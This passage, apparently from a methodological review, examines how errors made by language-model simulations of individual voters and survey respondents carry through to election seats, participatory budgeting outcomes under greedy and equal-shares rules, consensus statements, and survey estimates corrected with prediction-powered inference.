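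There is little evidence on voters who are nearly undecided, and none of it establishes how accurately current models predict their votes.

### Districts and seats

Many elections consist of separate contests, each with its own winner. Suppose a simulation understates a party's vote share by 3.3 points in every district, the same error as in the earlier example where 51% became 47.7%. In a two-party system, the party would then lose, in the simulation, every district it really won with less than 53.3% of the vote.

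How many seats the party loses from this error depends on how many districts it won narrowly. If it won 55 of 100 districts, 12 of them with less than 53.3% of the vote, it ends up with 43 seats and loses its majority. If it won all 55 with more than 53.3%, it loses no seats. The error in the national vote share is 3.3 points in both cases.

A simulation can match a party's national vote share exactly and still give it too few seats. Suppose a party really gets 52% in one district and 40% in another of the same size. A simulation that gives it 49% and 43% has the correct average of 46%, but shows the party losing the one seat it actually won. Gelman and colleagues describe how winner-take-all voting amplifies noise. A group that splits 10 to 8 counts as 18 to 0 at the next stage, so one wrong vote in a close group can change how the whole group's votes are counted.

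Errors can also cancel out in the seat count. Kang simulated South Korea's 2022 local elections, which included 17 contests for governor or metropolitan mayor. EXAONE predicted 12 wins for the conservative People Power Party and five for the Democratic Party, matching the real result. However, it predicted the correct winner in only 15 of the 17 contests, because it gave each party one contest that the other won.

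For the 2024 general election, Kang also simulated 244 districts separately, using the actual candidates. The simulation with Qwen matched the actual winner in 165 of them, or 68%. In the simulation, the Democrats won 124 seats and the People Power Party 118, compared with 155 and 86 in reality. If nearly all the errors were between these two parties, the simulation wrongly gave about 55 Democratic seats to the People Power Party and about 24 People Power Party seats to the Democrats. Unlike the national simulation of the same election, it put the Democrats first, but by six seats instead of 69.

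The wrong results were concentrated in competitive areas. The simulation predicted the right winner in every district of four areas that Kang describes as partisan strongholds, but in only 18% of the districts in South Chungcheong, a swing province. A small error is enough to change the winner of a close district, so this doesn't show that swing voters are harder to simulate. When Kang averaged the four models tested on the general elections, the largest errors in vote share were in the strongholds. The simulated Democratic share in South Jeolla was about 30 points too low, but even an error that large can leave a stronghold's winner unchanged.

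Chance probably also played a part. With 5,000 simulated voters, the number Kang gives for all the simulations, each district has only about 20, so random variation alone would typically move a district's vote share by about 11 points.

### State results in the 2024 US election

*General Decision Models* also simulated the 2024 presidential election state by state, with about 330,000 voters based on real social media users. The researchers built the model, SII-Decision-27B, to work like Jev. It received each voter's state, five demographic facts and recent posts, and returned the probability that the voter would choose Harris.

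The averaged probabilities gave the right winner in 47 of 51 contests (the 50 states and the District of Columbia), including 12 of 15 battleground states. An earlier simulation in which GPT-4o-mini wrote out each vote gave the right winner in 46 contests, including 11 battleground states, but its errors in vote share were only about half as large.

Many US states are so one-sided that it is easy to predict most of the winners. Picking each state's 2020 winner again would have been right in 45 of the 51 contests. All four of the new simulation's mistakes were states that Trump won and the simulation gave to Harris. Every simulation in the study overstated Harris's share, by two to six points on average, which is consistent with a shift toward her that changes the result only in close races.

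*FlockVote* (2025) describes a simulation of the same election that got only Nevada wrong, giving it to the Democrats by 0.17 points. The paper treats this as almost correct because the simulated margin was so narrow, but Trump won Nevada by about 3 points, so the simulation was off by a little over 3 points in the lead. Although this is a small error for a vote share, anyone who had to act on the predicted winner would have acted on the wrong one.

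### Individual accuracy and the winner

Few election simulation studies report both how many individual votes they predicted correctly and who won. SII-Decision-27B predicted 39.9% of individual answers correctly on a separate set of survey questions, but different people gave those answers, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the 330,000 simulated votes were right. Neruda and colleagues likewise took their figure for individual accuracy from other research. The two leading lists in the Czech election they simulated finished 0.7 points apart. Even their best models had an average error of about 2.5 points, which could easily have changed which list came first.

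Qi and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they measured individual accuracy and the error in the total for the same people. In a single run for 2016, Claude predicted 83.2% of voters correctly and Llama predicted 81.8%. Claude's Democratic share was off by 0.1 points, while Llama's was 4.7 points too low. In Argyle and colleagues' sample from the same survey, about 52% had voted for Hillary Clinton. If Qi and colleagues' sample was similarly divided, Claude's simulated voters would have elected Clinton and Llama's would have elected Trump, even though the models' individual accuracy differed by only 1.4 points.

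The longer of the two fairness prompts reduced Llama's error enough to make Clinton the winner again, but Llama's accuracy on individuals rose only to 82.4%.

Getting the winner right is also less informative when the sample isn't close. In 2020, Claude's Democratic share was about 3 points too low, but Joe Biden led comfortably among the survey's respondents, so an error of this size wouldn't have changed the winner. In the actual election, Biden received about 52.3% of the votes cast for the two main candidates, so the same error would have given Trump a majority of those votes.

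## How the decision procedure absorbs or passes on individual errors

A wrong simulated ballot can affect a decision only through the information the procedure takes from the ballots. A procedure that adds up the votes for each option ignores everything else on a ballot, including any mistakes there. Other procedures use whole ballots or depend on who cast them, so errors that don't affect the totals can still change the result.

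### What each procedure uses

In participatory budgeting, voters typically approve projects with known costs, and the city funds some of them from a fixed budget. The standard rule, called utilitarian greedy, goes through the projects from most to least approved and funds each one that still fits in the budget. It uses only each project's cost and number of approvals, so two electorates with the same approval totals get the same result, even if no ballot in one appears in the other.

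The method of equal shares uses whole ballots. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron introduced it for budgeting in 2021, and according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), cities in the Netherlands, Poland and Switzerland used it between 2023 and 2025. In its simplest version it works like this:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters. They can spend their shares only on projects they approved.
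2. For each project that its supporters can afford together, split the cost equally among them. A supporter who has less than that left pays everything they have, and the others make up the difference.
3. Fund the project with the lowest payment per supporter and deduct the payments.
4. Repeat until no group of supporters can afford another project.

If voter i has bᵢ left, the payment ρ for a project that costs c is the solution of

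Σ min(bᵢ, ρ) = c, summed over the project's supporters.

Under equal shares, a voter's approval of one project affects how much they can contribute to another. With 33 projects, the greedy rule requires only 33 vote totals, while equal shares depends on how many people cast each of about 8.6 billion possible ballots.

Both voting rules are anonymous, meaning that the result depends on which ballots were cast, not on who cast them. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025) restates equal shares using only the share of voters who cast each ballot. If a simulation gives two residents each other's ballots, the result stays the same, even though the simulation is wrong about both residents.

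Both residents get the decision their own ballots would have produced, so someone who cares only about the outcome may see no harm in this. But a resident who looked up the ballot cast in her name would find someone else's opinions on it.

### A budget vote with ten voters

Suppose ten voters have a budget of 10,000 francs, or 1,000 each under equal shares. A playground, a library and a cycle path cost 2,800 francs each, and a skate park costs 3,000. Seven voters want the first three projects, and the other three want only the skate park.

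| Voter | Real ballot | Simulated ballot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Playground, library, cycle path | Library, cycle path |
| 2 | Playground, library, cycle path | Playground, cycle path |
| 3 | Playground, library, cycle path | Playground, library |
| 4–7 | Playground, library, cycle path | Playground, library, cycle path |
| 8 | Skate park | Skate park, playground |
| 9 | Skate park | Skate park, library |
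| 10 | Skate park | Skate park, cycle path |

With the real ballots, greedy funds the three projects that have seven approvals each, leaving 1,600 francs, which isn't enough for the skate park. Equal shares funds the playground and the library (taking tied projects in the order listed), each at 400 francs per supporter. The seven majority voters then have 1,400 francs left between them, too little for the cycle path. The three minority voters put in 1,000 francs each, which funds the skate park.

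Each project gets the same total in the simulated ballots as in the real ones, and all three minority voters still approve the skate park. Of the 40 yes/no answers, 34 are correct, or 85%. But voter 8 now helps pay for the playground and voter 9 for the library, so the skate park's supporters have only 2,200 francs left. The cycle path's supporters have 3,000 francs, enough to fund it. The minority loses its only project because its simulated members also approve projects that are popular with the other voters.

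Greedy absorbs the error, giving the same result for both sets of ballots, but only because it leaves the minority with nothing in either case.

Swapping voter 1's real ballot with voter 8's makes all eight of their answers wrong, so accuracy falls to 80%, but the skate park still wins under equal shares. The earlier, more accurate simulation gets the wrong result because its errors break up a group of identical ballots.

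Equal shares guarantees groups whose members agree sufficiently representation in proportion to their size. In the example, 30% of the voters agree on a project that costs 30% of the budget. The rule still satisfies this guarantee with the simulated ballots, since each simulated minority voter approved a project that won. But because the guarantee applies only to the preferences on the ballots, it can't protect people whose simulated ballots are wrong.

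Errors of this kind are likely if models assign people answers that are too typical, as Suchecki and Florès found. *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (2023) measures how sensitive a particular vote is to ballot errors. The method adds random noise to real ballots and finds the lowest noise level at which the outcome changes at least half the time. But a tendency to add popular projects to minority ballots is a systematic error, and it could change a result that withstands random noise.

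### When it matters who cast the ballot

When a procedure uses weighted votes, vetoes or electoral districts, its outcome depends on which person casts which vote. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir et al., 2025) proposes that language models vote on behalf of people who invest through mutual funds. Fund managers currently cast most of these votes, and only 2% of eligible investors joined a Vanguard pilot programme that let them choose a voting policy.

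In this proposal, an investor who put sᵢ into the fund has the weight vᵢ = sᵢ / Σsⱼ, and the fund's support for a resolution is

Σ vᵢ × P(investor i supports it).

Suppose one investor holds 40% of a fund and 600 others hold 0.1% each. If the large investor supports a resolution and a small one opposes it, swapping their ballots lowers support by 39.9 percentage points when votes are weighted by holdings, but doesn't change it when each investor has one vote.

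Errors also cancel less when weights are unequal. With independent errors of standard deviation σ, the weighted average has variance σ²Σvᵢ², so it is as accurate as an equally weighted average of 1/Σvᵢ² people. For this fund, that is about six people out of 601. If σ is 30 points, the estimate of total support is typically off by 12 points, compared with 1.2 if everyone had equal weight.

Power can become similarly concentrated when voters delegate their votes to other people. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) measures this concentration with a number that equals the count of delegates when they hold equal power and approaches 1 when one delegate holds nearly all of it.

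When one voter has a veto, swapping two ballots can reverse a decision without changing the vote count. If a committee's chair has a veto and votes no while the other four members vote yes, the proposal fails. If the simulation swaps the chair's ballot with another member's, the count is still four to one, but the proposal passes. Swapping ballots between districts can also change who wins a seat without changing the overall vote count.

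### Simulated voters in 363 elections

In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) tested how well different voting rules absorb errors by simulated voters. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* reports the results of this study, which used more than 50,000 voting personas. The personas came from ANES respondents in three US elections and from residents of Aarau, a Swiss town that let them allocate 50,000 francs in 2023 and chose the winners by the method of equal shares.

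Before the vote, Aarau's residents also answered a survey with five hypothetical projects. The real ballot had 33 projects, from a herb garden to a water playground. The prompts for Aarau described people's demographics, political interests, preferred kinds of projects and expectations about the outcome. Six language models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B, filled in the ballots.

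| Setting | Options | Real voters simulated | Simulated elections | Individual agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US presidential elections | 2 | 17,010 | 21 | 84.5% |
| Aarau, survey | 5 | 3,314 | 207 | 28.0% |
| Aarau, actual vote | 33 | 505 | 135 | 5.7% |

Each of the 363 elections combines a model, a set of personal facts, a ballot format and a voting rule. The human votes behind them come from only three US elections and one town, so they aren't 363 independent decisions.

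Majumdar and colleagues compare two ballots by looking at pairs of projects. If a voter approves the herb garden but not the water playground, the herb garden ranks higher on that ballot. Individual agreement is the share of the human ballot's rankings that also appear on the simulated one. Pairs that are tied on a ballot don't count.

This is a demanding measure when there are many options, and 5.7% doesn't mean that only 5.7% of yes/no answers were right. But it is still a very poor score. If a simulated ballot approves k of m projects at random, it reproduces on average

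k(m − k) / [m(m − 1)]

of a voter's rankings. For three projects out of 33 that is 8.5%, and for two out of five it is 30%. The chance level varies somewhat by ballot format, so these are rough comparisons, but individual agreement in Aarau is about what random ballots would give. The US figure is well above the 50% expected from guessing between two candidates, but the prompts included party identification.

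The same person's simulated ballot also changed with the ballot format. Aarau's real voters were 97.1% consistent across formats, compared with 69% to 76% for the models whose figures Majumdar and colleagues list. Changing the ballot format can therefore change whom a simulation appears to represent.

### Why the collective results agree more

To compare outcomes, Majumdar and colleagues treat winning projects as ranked above losing ones and apply the same measure. Agreement was much higher than for individual ballots. It averaged 69.9% under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, another proportional method, which they report as 31.6% higher than under greedy. They conclude that fair voting methods are more resilient to the models' errors.

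Part of the difference arises because equal shares funds more projects. It can pass over one expensive popular project and fund several cheap ones instead. The pairwise measure tends to be higher when there are more winners. Two outcomes that each contain seven winners chosen at random from 33 projects agree on 17% of rankings on average, while two with 17 winners each agree on 26%.

Majumdar and colleagues controlled for this by counting only as many equal-shares winners as greedy had, choosing the most popular ones. Agreement was still 22.8% higher than under greedy. But the projects that remain after this control are both popular and affordable enough for equal shares to fund. They would probably win with almost any plausible set of ballots, so they are a weak test of a simulation.

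Majumdar and colleagues attribute much of the resilience to cheap projects, which need little support to win under equal shares. In Aarau, the budget was large enough to fund at least 19 of the 33 projects. When the researchers removed 80% of the real voters at random, equal shares still funded about 83% of the original winners. If 17 of 33 projects win, keeping 14 of them gives a pairwise agreement of 67%, close to the 69.9% for simulated voters. This shows that equal shares can produce a similar result with little information about the electorate. It doesn't prove that a simulation with no real preferences would do as well, because the remaining fifth of the voters did express theirs.

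Popular projects alone could therefore account for much of the agreement. A model might put festivals and football on many ballots because residents generally like them, without being able to predict which residents like which projects.

When Majumdar and colleagues left people's preferred kinds of projects out of the prompts, agreement fell by 18.1%, more than when they left out any other kind of information. This suggests that the personal information helped. However, a model given hundreds of profiles favouring green space will approve green projects more often overall, even if it matches those approvals badly to individuals. The study's benchmark, a neural network trained on the same personal information, did slightly better than the language models, but that doesn't show whether the information helped them match approvals to individuals.

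A more direct test would shuffle each project's simulated approvals among the voters and count the ballots again. Greedy would give the same result, so its agreement can't depend on which approvals appear together. If agreement under equal shares also stayed the same, the projects' popularity would be enough to explain it. If it fell, the simulated ballots would contain useful information about which preferences go together, though the ballots could still be matched to the wrong voters.

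Majority rule in the US elections absorbed errors too. In the 2020 sample, the leading candidate was 16 points ahead among the human voters but only about 5 points ahead in GPT-4o mini's simulation. The pairwise measure still counts this as perfect agreement, because there were only two candidates and the same one won.

### Filling in for people who abstain

Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether simulated voters could make up for low turnout. They took 252 people who had completed both surveys and voted in Aarau, removed those who resembled likely abstainers, and replaced some of them with simulated voters. If C₀ is the outcome's agreement with the full human vote after the removal, and C₁ is its agreement once simulated voters are added, then

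recovery = (C₁ − C₀) / (1 − C₀).

A recovery of 1 means the simulated voters restored the original outcome exactly. The benefit was largest for people with low engagement. Under equal shares, using GPT-3.5 to represent 94 of these 126 people recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement than representing randomly chosen voters. For people without the typical traits of abstainers, simulated voters did no better than in the random comparison.

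These percentages depend on very few projects. In each of the three groups of likely abstainers (those with low engagement, low digital skills or low trust in institutions), the recovery under equal shares involved only two or three, so one borderline project could change the result considerably. Majumdar and colleagues don't advocate replacing people who abstain, and they exclude deliberate abstention from the cases they have in mind.

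People who complete surveys may also differ from the rest of the electorate. In *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, the real ballots of 222 survey respondents reproduced only 66% of the full outcome under the greedy rule. Even perfect simulations of those respondents would have produced the same error.

### Decisions with several rounds

Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, imagines a digital "voting avatar" for every citizen that follows debates and votes repeatedly on improved versions of a proposal. An early error can then change later versions of the proposal. If an avatar has a 98% chance of being right in each of 20 rounds, and its errors are independent, it has only a 67% chance of making no mistakes.

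Jarrett and colleagues define what it would mean to represent people equally well throughout such a process. Let x be the situation so far, such as the question and a draft statement, and let u be what the participants say. The real participants say u with probability π*(u | x), and the simulated ones with probability π̃(u | x). A mechanism τ, for example a mediator, turns x and u into the next situation, x′. A function Q assigns each participant a value for a situation and what people say in it. The expected value one step later is

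(B_{π,τ} Q)(x, u) = E[Q(x′, u′)],

where x′ comes from the mechanism and u′ is what participants with behaviour π say in response. There are three ways in which the simulated group could be equivalent to the real one:

- Equal answers: π̃(u | x) = π*(u | x) for every situation and everything that people might say.
- Equal steps: B_{π̃,τ} Q = B_{π*,τ} Q for every mechanism and value function under consideration. After any single step, the expected value is the same.
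- Equal payoffs: B¹_{π̃,τ} ⋯ Bᵀ_{π̃,τ} Q = B¹_{π*,τ} ⋯ Bᵀ_{π*,τ} Q, where T is the number of rounds and Q gives the final payoffs. Only the expected payoffs from the whole process have to be the same.

Equal answers imply equal steps, and equal steps imply equal payoffs, but the reverse needn't hold. Jarrett and colleagues prove this with a simulated group that always gets the content right but writes everything in one style. If style doesn't affect the mechanism or the payoffs, the group satisfies the payoff condition, but it fails the step condition because Q can be any function in the set, including one that scores a particular style higher.

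This is why matching single answers is too strict a requirement. Jarrett and colleagues also find it too lax for imperfect copies, which are the only kind anyone can build. An imperfect representative can score well on single answers and still make the one mistake that changes the final decision, whereas a perfect copy of everyone's behaviour must produce the same payoffs.

Jarrett and colleagues therefore judge a representative by the largest difference in expected payoffs across a chosen set of mechanisms and payoff functions. The verdict depends on this set, so a representative that is good enough with one mediator may not be good enough in a vote with vetoes.

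The payoff condition also applies to the group as a whole. If the procedure is anonymous and two people's simulations each behave like the other person, everyone's expected payoff stays the same, so by this definition the group is represented perfectly.

### Replacing one critique or everyone's

In Jarrett and colleagues' consensus discussions, the digital representatives wrote only the participants' critiques of the mediator's draft. The dataset contained 1,662 discussions, and none of the people or questions used for evaluation had appeared in training.

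The representatives were versions of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla with 1 billion or 30 billion parameters, and the mediator was a 70-billion-parameter version. All are far weaker than current models. Each representative received the opinion of the person it represented on the question, along with that person's opinions and critiques from other discussions. This information predicted critiques much better than demographics did, and adding demographics made hardly any difference.

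One participant supported a tax on large fortunes but worried that a severe tax would drive wealthy people away. The small fine-tuned model's critique agreed with the draft and left out this worry, while the large fine-tuned model's critique agreed but included it. A critique that only approves gives the mediator no reason to revise the draft, so the small model left out the part that could have affected the outcome.

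Jarrett and colleagues then replaced either one person's critique or everyone's with simulated versions, and had the mediator write a new consensus statement. A payoff model estimated how much the people whose critiques were replaced would agree with the new statement, and a larger language model, PaLM 2, compared it with the statement based on the real critiques.

With fine-tuned representatives, estimated agreement fell little or not at all, whether they replaced one critique or all of them. Without fine-tuning, it fell significantly in both cases. By contrast, when only one critique was simulated, PaLM 2 rated the statements from all the representatives about equally well, with the weakest model's statements scoring 13% below those based on real critiques. When all the critiques were simulated, that gap grew to 30%, and the large fine-tuned model did notably better than the others.

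When one person's critique is simulated, the payoff measure covers only that person. A poor representative could therefore lower that person's estimated agreement even though the group's statement scored about as well as before. Language models produce both measures, however, and Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that people would have to confirm whether they felt represented.

### What happens to a dissenter

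Jarrett and colleagues attribute the small effect of replacing one critique to the mediator, which they observed "disregards outlier critiques", though they give no figures for this. This behavior would explain why a single bad representative does little damage to the statement. If a representative wrongly makes a moderate person sound extreme, the mediator ignores that critique and relies on the others.

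If a person really does disagree with the group, the mediator would also give little weight to her own critique, so replacing it with a bad simulation hardly changes the statement. Her representative can therefore pass a test based on outcomes whatever it writes.

Her representative may also make her sound less unusual than she is. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model a representative that starts from a general expectation μ about what people want. A member whose true preference is θ reveals some information, and the representative's expected output is

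λθ + (1 − λ)μ,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the member reveals more. The group's decision is the average of these outputs.

Suppose the model's default prediction is that people choose 50 on a 100-point scale. Four members of a group want 50 and the fifth wants 90, so the correct average is 58. If λ is one half for everyone, the model represents the first four exactly but represents the fifth as wanting 70. The decision drops to 54, and the whole error falls on the member who differs from the default prediction.

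If two members differ from the expectation by the same amount in opposite directions, their errors cancel and the decision is exact, though both are misrepresented. In Chen and colleagues' model, members with conflicting preferences also reveal more to their representatives, because each wants to stop the other from moving the decision away from their own preference. Revealing information takes effort, so an unusual member has to work harder to be represented as well as someone who matches the expectation.

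Misrepresenting one dissenter can also weaken another's objection. Suppose two people in a group of five object to a draft for the same reason, which is enough for the mediator to take the objection seriously. If one representative turns its person's objection into mild approval, the other objection becomes an outlier, and the mediator may ignore it even though it was reported accurately. The skate park lost the budget vote in a similar way, because its supporters' money went elsewhere.

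A procedure that gave more weight to lone objections would protect real dissenters better. It would also let a single faulty representative obstruct the group, because the mediator has only the text of a critique and can't tell whether the person being represented would agree with it.

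## Which evidence each use requires

A test of a simulation is useful only if it measures what someone will rely on. The table gives a test for each of six common uses, with the simplest baseline a simulation should beat.

| Use | Quantity to check | Simplest baseline | Result that would show failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimating an average | Simulated average minus human average, on questions without published results | The model's direct estimate, or the last survey's average | Error no smaller than the baseline's |
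| Estimating a distribution | Distance between simulated and human distributions, and their spread | The model's direct estimate of each option's percentage | Distance clearly larger than between two human samples of the same size |
| Estimating a group's share | Signed error for each group, with an interval | The overall share, used for every group | Interval excludes zero, or error no smaller than the baseline's |
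| Estimating a treatment effect | Simulated effect minus the effect in a human experiment | No effect, or the average effect of similar treatments | Error no smaller than the baseline's |
| Predicting the winner of a vote | Signed error in the lead, over several close votes | The previous winner wins again | Typical error as large as the leads in question |
| Predicting one person's answer | Correlation across people on each question, or de-meaned R² | The item mean, or the most common answer, for everyone | Accuracy no higher than the baseline's, or a correlation that survives shuffling answers between people |

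None of these baselines needs personas, so if a simulation of thousands of people is no more accurate than the baselines, the personas have added nothing. This happened in Doudkin's study, where his direct estimates were more accurate than his panels in all nine pairings.

Some uses need other tests. A company that wants to sort its customers into types, for example, needs complete sets of answers that resemble real people's, so it should measure something like the respondent coverage gap.

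### Checking one question and simulating another

Checking a simulated share of yes answers to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,000 human answers. A researcher who has those answers already knows the real share to within 3 points and hardly needs the simulation. Researchers therefore tend to check a model on some questions and then use it to simulate answers to others. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this approach "validate-then-simulate".

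The approach depends on accuracy carrying over from the questions already checked to the new one, which may not happen. In Wang's European study, one model ranked countries well on trust in the police but in nearly reverse order on gay rights. A researcher who had checked only the police question would have been wrong to trust the gay rights ranking.

The alternative is to ask some real people the new question and use their answers to correct the simulation. There is no standard number of people to ask. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the number depends on the response rate, how much answers vary and which subgroup the researcher cares about, among other things.

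### Correcting a simulated average

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, combines many predictions with a small number of real answers. Broska, Howes and van Loon brought it to sociology in 2025 under the name "mixed subjects design", using language models to make the predictions. For averages, prediction-powered inference follows the same logic as the difference estimator, an older tool in survey statistics.

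Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a country supports a policy:

1. Simulate a very large number of people, using profiles from a census file. Suppose 58% of them say yes.
2. Ask a random sample of 1,000 real people from the same population. Suppose 51% say yes.
3. Simulate those same 1,000 people. Suppose 57% of the simulated answers are yes.
4. The simulation is 6 points too high for the people who really answered, so subtract 6 from 58. The estimate is 52%.

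If the model overstates support by the same amount in the sample and the population, the overstatement cancels out. The estimate is still one point above the human sample's 51%, because the model predicts slightly more support in the population than among the people sampled. The sample seems, by chance, to contain too few of the kinds of people who say yes.

The four steps amount to a small adjustment of the human average:

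estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average of population − simulated average of sample).

In the example, λ is 1. A smaller λ gives the simulation less influence, which is better when its predictions are weak. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic later developed PPI++, a version of the method that chooses λ from the data.

To see how much the simulation helps, let n be the number of human answers and σ² their variance. Let r be the correlation between simulated and real answers across people on this question, and k the spread of the simulated answers as a fraction of the human spread. If the simulated population is very large,

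variance of the estimate = (σ²/n) × (1 + λ²k² − 2λrk).

The variance is smallest when λ = r/k, where it equals (σ²/n) × (1 − r²). With that λ, n human answers give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − r²) human answers would give on their own.

| r | 1,000 human answers are worth, best λ | 1,000 human answers are worth, λ = 1 and k = 0.63 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 716 |
| 0.2 | 1,042 | 873 |
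| 0.5 | 1,333 | 1,304 |
| 0.7 | 1,961 | 1,942 |

The digital twins in the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, where k was 0.63, roughly match the row for 0.2. Using the twins' predictions at full strength would make the estimate worse than ignoring them. With λ at about 0.32, the predictions would be as useful as 42 extra interviews.

Individual fidelity is therefore useful even to someone who only wants an average. Suppose two simulations both have exactly the right average, but one has an r of 0.5 and the other assigns its answers to people at random. Combined with 1,000 human answers, the first is as useful as 333 more interviews, and the second adds nothing. The exact average doesn't count toward either figure because the researcher can't know that it is exact without asking people.

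The size of the simulated population also matters, because half of the reduction in variance disappears if it is only as large as the human sample. The method also can't repair a bad human sample. If people who distrust the government don't answer surveys, the correction won't reflect their views either.

### Measured savings

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, measured how much this method saves on two large US surveys. They used 46 health questions from the National Health Interview Survey and 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey. For the large population, they used more than three million profiles from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which included age, sex, race, education, occupation and income.

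The study compared language models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Qwen3) with conventional statistical models trained on survey answers. The table shows the average gain in effective sample size when estimating averages.

| Source of predictions | Health questions | Opinion questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained on earlier years of the survey | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Model trained on the same year | 9.8% | 6.5% |
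| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

In a survey of 1,000 people, the best language model would save fewer than 30 interviews. This gain of 2.8% corresponds to a correlation (r) of only about 0.17. Gains were much larger for some questions, at about 34% to 36% for self-rated health, physical limitations and minutes of vigorous exercise. They were usually smaller for regression coefficients, such as the difference between men and women after adjusting for age and education.

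Richer profiles would probably raise r. The two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues collected greatly improved individual predictions, but the method requires the same kind of profile for the large population as for the sample, and nobody has such interviews for three million people. For now, most researchers will have to use census facts.

Language models have a clearer advantage on new questions, which have no earlier answers to train on. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.443 with people's answers. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people's answers and 0.46 after training on 1,000.

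*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines a language model's "equivalent sample size" as the number of training answers a conventional model needs to match it. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's equivalent sample size is somewhere below 1,000 people. This is easily confused with effective sample size, which measures a survey's precision. With a correlation of 0.443, GPT-5-mini would make a survey of 1,000 people about as precise as one of 1,240, so it would add about as much precision as 240 more interviews.

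*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) combines the correction with better prompts or fine-tuning. Ahn and colleagues cite this approach as a way to reduce bias in population estimates.

Without a correction, generating more simulated answers can make the confidence interval misleading, because the interval narrows while the bias remains. In an illustration from *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025), intervals based on 18 or more simulated answers were too narrow to contain the true average.

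### Calibration without answers to the new question

*SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a calibration method for cases where a company has its customers' answers to old questions but none to the new one. The method uses digital twins to learn how answers to different questions relate, then applies those relationships to real people's answers.

For example, suppose a streaming service wants to predict who will like a new film. Its twins rate the new film and 249 old ones. A regression on these ratings might find that twins who like two particular old films also tend to like the new one. The service then applies the regression to customers' real ratings of the old films. Each twin's ratings needn't match its customer's, as long as ratings of different films are related in similar ways among twins and customers.

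Fan and colleagues tested this on 500 users of the film-rating site MovieLens, holding out each of 250 films in turn. The average correlation between predicted and real ratings was 0.349 for the raw twins. Adding each user's ratings of the other films to the prompt raised it to 0.406, and the best calibration method reached 0.516. With a well-tuned correction, 1,000 human answers would be as informative as about 1,140 at a correlation of 0.349, and about 1,360 at 0.516.

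Both baselines in this comparison use a language model. A simpler baseline would be each user's average rating for other films, since some people give nearly everything four stars. It needs no twins and no ratings of the new film, so it would help show how much of the gain comes from the relationships the twins provide.

On Twin-2K-500, the best calibration method improved the correlation for all 13 kinds of digital twin, by 11% to 417%. The 417% gain was for a fine-tuned model that went from the lowest correlation of the 13 (0.058) to the highest (0.299). That is still a modest correlation: 1,000 human answers combined with predictions of that quality would be about as informative as 1,100 human answers alone.

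A second version of the method estimates the distribution of answers to the new question. It needs less human data because it uses only the distributions of human answers to the old questions, not anyone's individual answers. It weights the twins so that their answers to the old questions match those distributions as closely as possible, then applies the same weights to their answers to the new question. It also adds artificial respondents, each always choosing the same option, to cover options the twins rarely pick.

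Fan and colleagues report that this reduced four measures of distance from the human distribution by 46% to 57%, on MovieLens and on a set of opinion questions called OpinionQA. The ICML 2026 abstract of *SYN-DIGITS* instead gives improvements of up to 50% for individuals and 50% to 90% for distributions, so the size of the benefit evidently depends on the version and the experiments.

The method relies on answers to different questions being related in similar ways for twins and people. Other studies found that models often distort these relationships. Fan and colleagues found that the main patterns in the twins' answers were much more similar to the human patterns than chance would produce. This similarity is enough for calibration to help on average, but it doesn't guarantee that the relationships hold for a particular new question.

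### Treatment effects

A treatment effect is the difference between two averages, one for people who received a treatment (such as a message about climate change) and one for people who didn't. If a simulation's averages are both 10 points too high, the effect is still correct. If one average is 1 point too high and the other is 1 point too low, both are close to correct, but the effect is off by 2 points. Many messages change opinions by about that much, so the simulated effect could be twice the real one, or zero.

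In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether simulations with more realistic answers also estimate treatment effects more accurately. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 climate messages or none. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to act.

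The models' answers differed from real people's by 24 to 26 points out of 100 on average, nearly as accurate as two regression methods trained on human answers, which were off by 23 to 24 points. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, compared with only 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. Across countries, the rank correlation between the error in answers and the error in effects was 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, only three countries ranked in the top ten for both realistic answers and accurate effects.

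Li and Ji compared how realistic different prompts' answers were using only people who had seen no message, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. The prompt with the most realistic answers, which gave the model examples from similar respondents, increased the error in the estimated effect of a message in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's estimates of climate action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

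By contrast, a prompt that told the models to reason from a psychological theory about values and beliefs reduced the error in eight of the nine, but its answers weren't consistently more realistic. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini also produced a correlation of 0.75 between people's beliefs and actions, while the human correlation was 0.11.

Li and Ji measured realism mainly by average error, which favours predictions near the item mean. A better measure of individual fidelity might track treatment effects more closely, but it would still be limited because each participant is in only one condition, and nobody observes how the same person would have answered in the other. The three models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. Two further experiments on climate communication, in 12 and 27 countries, again showed no consistent relationship between realism and how accurately the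 models predicted treatment effects.

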